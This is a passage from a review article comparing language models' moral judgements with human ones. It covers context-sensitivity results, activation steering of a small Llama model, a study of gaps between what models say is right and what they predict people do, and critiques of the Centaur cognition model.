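| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 35% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

The last three columns are rank correlations between people's shifts and the model's. The clearest example of the researchers' point is OpenHermes, a small open model that agreed with people on only about a third of the base dilemmas, but whose shifts for benefits and emotion matched people's better than GPT-5.1's did.

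It is still an exception. Across all 22 models, the average of a model's three correlations has a correlation of about 0.6 with its base agreement. Base agreement is therefore a useful but unreliable guide to agreement on shifts. The article's main text describes the two as "largely detached", which is too strong. Its appendix more accurately describes them as partly detached.

The survey is also too small to measure how people's shifts differ from one dilemma to another. About 33 people saw each version of a dilemma, so chance alone would give the difference between two versions a standard deviation of roughly 11 percentage points. The reported effect sizes imply that the standard deviation of people's measured shifts across dilemmas was about 11 points for benefits, 15 for emotion and 16 for relationships. Chance could therefore account for all of the variation for benefits and about half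 of it for emotion and relationships. Even a model that matched people perfectly would have scored poorly, so the low correlations are weak evidence that models respond to the wrong dilemmas. A fair test would need about ten times as many people.

Individual dilemmas suggest where models and people may really differ. In one, a soldier has orders to stand down while civilians are in danger. All three variations of this dilemma changed people's judgements a lot but barely changed the models', perhaps because training rewards models for following instructions. In a dilemma about assisted death, vivid descriptions of agony also left most models' judgements unchanged, and safety training may have already fixed the answer.

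The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models in this study followed the rules more strictly than their predecessors and responded less to context. GPT-5.1's judgements shifted less than people's in response to every variation, and letting the model reason before answering changed its average shifts by at most 1.4 percentage points. Newer versions have since replaced the models tested, and the results may not hold for them.

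### How sensitive should a model be?

A model that shifts less than people isn't necessarily worse, because the three variations differ in whether they give anyone a reason to change their mind. If killing the gang leader prevents further crimes, that is relevant, and the base dilemma arguably left it out. The screams on the recording are closer to a change in presentation, since anyone could have guessed that the hostages were terrified. Relationships are harder to classify, because many people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, but few would want a judge or a hospital administrator to decide that way.

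Designers may be able to control how much context shifts a model's judgements. Sauter and Schirmer recorded the internal activity of a small Llama model, meaning the numbers it computes while processing a text, for pairs of base and varied dilemmas. They averaged the differences within each pair, giving more weight to dilemmas in which the variation had changed the model's answer. Adding a multiple of this average to the model's activity made it more sensitive to that kind of context. Subtracting it made the model less sensitive and in some cases reversed the shift. The model's scores on general tests fell by one to three percentage points.

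The researchers suggest muting sensitivity in a legal assistant and tuning a personal assistant to its user's values. The method works only if the designer already knows how sensitive the model should be, and it has so far worked on one small model. Still, it lets a designer copy people's responsiveness to consequences without their responsiveness to a well-written description of suffering, whereas training on people's verdicts alone would teach a model both.

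### What is right, what people do, and what the model would do

All these comparisons depend on which question the researchers ask. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment in which six models answered three different questions about the same situations. Someone witnesses a crime and knows the person responsible. The crime is an assault, a burglary or a fraud, at one of four levels of severity. The assaults, for example, range from a shove in a hallway to a beating that breaks bones. The culprit is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. With several wordings of each, this made 1,296 prompts. Each asked one of these questions:

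- Is it right to report it in that situation?
- Do people report it in that situation?
- Do you report it in that situation?

The models judged reporting the crime to be right in more than 90% of cases, and in more than 90% they answered that they would report it themselves. They predicted that people would report only about half the time. All six models were more likely to favour reporting when the crime was serious and less likely when the culprit was close to the witness, but closeness had a far larger effect on their predictions about people than on their other answers.

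For example, OpenAI's o3-mini was given a scenario in which a witness's best friend commits a burglary. It answered that reporting the friend is right, because personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the duty to act, but that people don't do it, because loyalty may override the impulse to report.

The researchers call the gap between the models' predictions and their decisions an inconsistency, though a person can think most people would protect a friend and still report the friend herself without contradiction. The gap matters more when somebody confuses a decision with a prediction. A psychologist who asked a model "do you report it?" in place of human participants would get a statement of what is right and mistake it for a prediction of behaviour. Someone who wants to know how his sister will react to a confession needs a prediction, and a model that answered with its own standards would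 mislead him.

The gap also shows that a machine imitating people's behaviour could act very differently from one imitating their judgements. If the models' predictions are right, the first machine would stay silent about roughly half of these crimes, including serious ones by friends and relatives. A machine that followed the models' answers about what is right would report even minor offences by close family, such as a brother shoving someone in a hallway.

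The study has no adequate human data on either answer, so it would be a mistake to treat the first as people's moral view and the second as their weakness. People may think it is wrong to report a close relative for a minor offence, in which case the models disagree with them about morality as well as behaviour. The researchers suggest that a model which gives loyalty little weight may reflect some cultures' values more than others'.

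In a pilot with four annotators and 80 scenarios, the models' predictions ranked the scenarios in nearly the same order as the annotators' answers did, but were off by about 23 percentage points on average. However, according to the article, the annotators decided whether someone *should* report each case. That is closer to the first question than to the second, which the pilot was meant to check. Asking a few hundred people all three questions would settle much of this.

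The experiment also suggests another explanation for the models' weak response to relationships in Contextual MoralChoice, where they chose between first-person actions such as "I kill the leader". Models may apply what they have learned about loyalty only when predicting what other people would do. If so, asking them what most people would do might bring their shifts closer to human ones. Sauter and Schirmer's dataset would make this easy to test.

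### Centaur

Most language models learn about people's choices only indirectly, from what people write. To build Centaur, a team led by Marcel Binz further trained Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) presents Centaur as a model that can predict human behaviour "in any experiment expressible in natural language". Its imitation of human choices is therefore not limited to one context, and its makers offer it as a first step towards a unified theory of cognition.

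Centaur's developers tested it on six further kinds of experiment, including one on moral decisions, and say that none of the six appeared in the training data in any form. Centaur predicted people's choices well in all six, and more consistently than smaller models or models without the extra training.

It is less clear how much transfer this involved. *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, an account from Helmholtz Munich, the research centre behind the model, says that the training experiments also covered moral dilemmas. Both statements can be true if the training data contained different moral experiments from the one in the test. Centaur would then have applied what it learned from one moral experiment to another, which is useful but less remarkable than learning about morality from gambling and memory tasks.

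The extra training made no visible difference on the rewording test, which was harder. Centaur's ratings of the reworded scenarios correlated at 0.61 with people's, compared with 0.64 for the Llama model it came from. This is one test with 30 sentences, and rating an act from -4 to +4 may differ from most of the tasks Centaur learned from. But the result counts against the claim that Centaur can predict behaviour in *any* experiment that people can put into words. Whalen reports in *Groundbreaking new AI trained on psychology studies can predict human behavior* that Binz has said other researchers need to validate the model. Whalen adds that the data came mainly from educated people in industrialised Western countries, and that the team plans to quadruple the data and include a broader range of people.

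Schröder and colleagues also cite a mathematical argument by van Rooij and others that no feasible method can find, from observations of behaviour alone, a model that responds as people do to every possible input. Developers trained these models by feasible methods, so there must be inputs on which the models fail. Few people expected perfection, and the argument doesn't show how common the failures are or whether they occur in cases that matter.

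Other critics question whether Centaur would explain anything even if it predicted well. Schröder and colleagues summarise three objections by Bowers and others:

1. Centaur's makers didn't put it through difficult tests.
2. The limits of human cognition don't constrain it, so it can behave in ways no person could.
3. Nobody has shown how to extract a psychological theory from a language model.

The second objection is the most serious for a model of moral judgement. Much of the evidence about how people judge comes from the effects of their limits. They answer differently under time pressure, and they seem to use rules to avoid the effort of imagining a negotiation. A model without those limits might learn the resulting answers from data, but nothing would lead it to produce them where nobody had measured the effect of hurry or effort. The argument for Centaur is that a model can't predict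 160 experiments without capturing something they have in common. Even if so, it could have captured regularities in people's answers rather than the mental steps behind them.

The third objection can be partly answered. Psychologists could use Centaur to find out what a simpler theory has missed, as researchers did with the neural network trained on the Moral Machine's data, and could do so for many kinds of judgement at once. But the Moral Machine network only had to predict more dilemmas of the kind it was trained on, and its accuracy on those was close to the limit. On an unfamiliar moral question, Centaur's prediction may differ from a theory's because the theory is wrong or because Centaur fails to distinguish two different acts, such as shaming an elder and shaving him. Psychologists would have to ask people to find out which.
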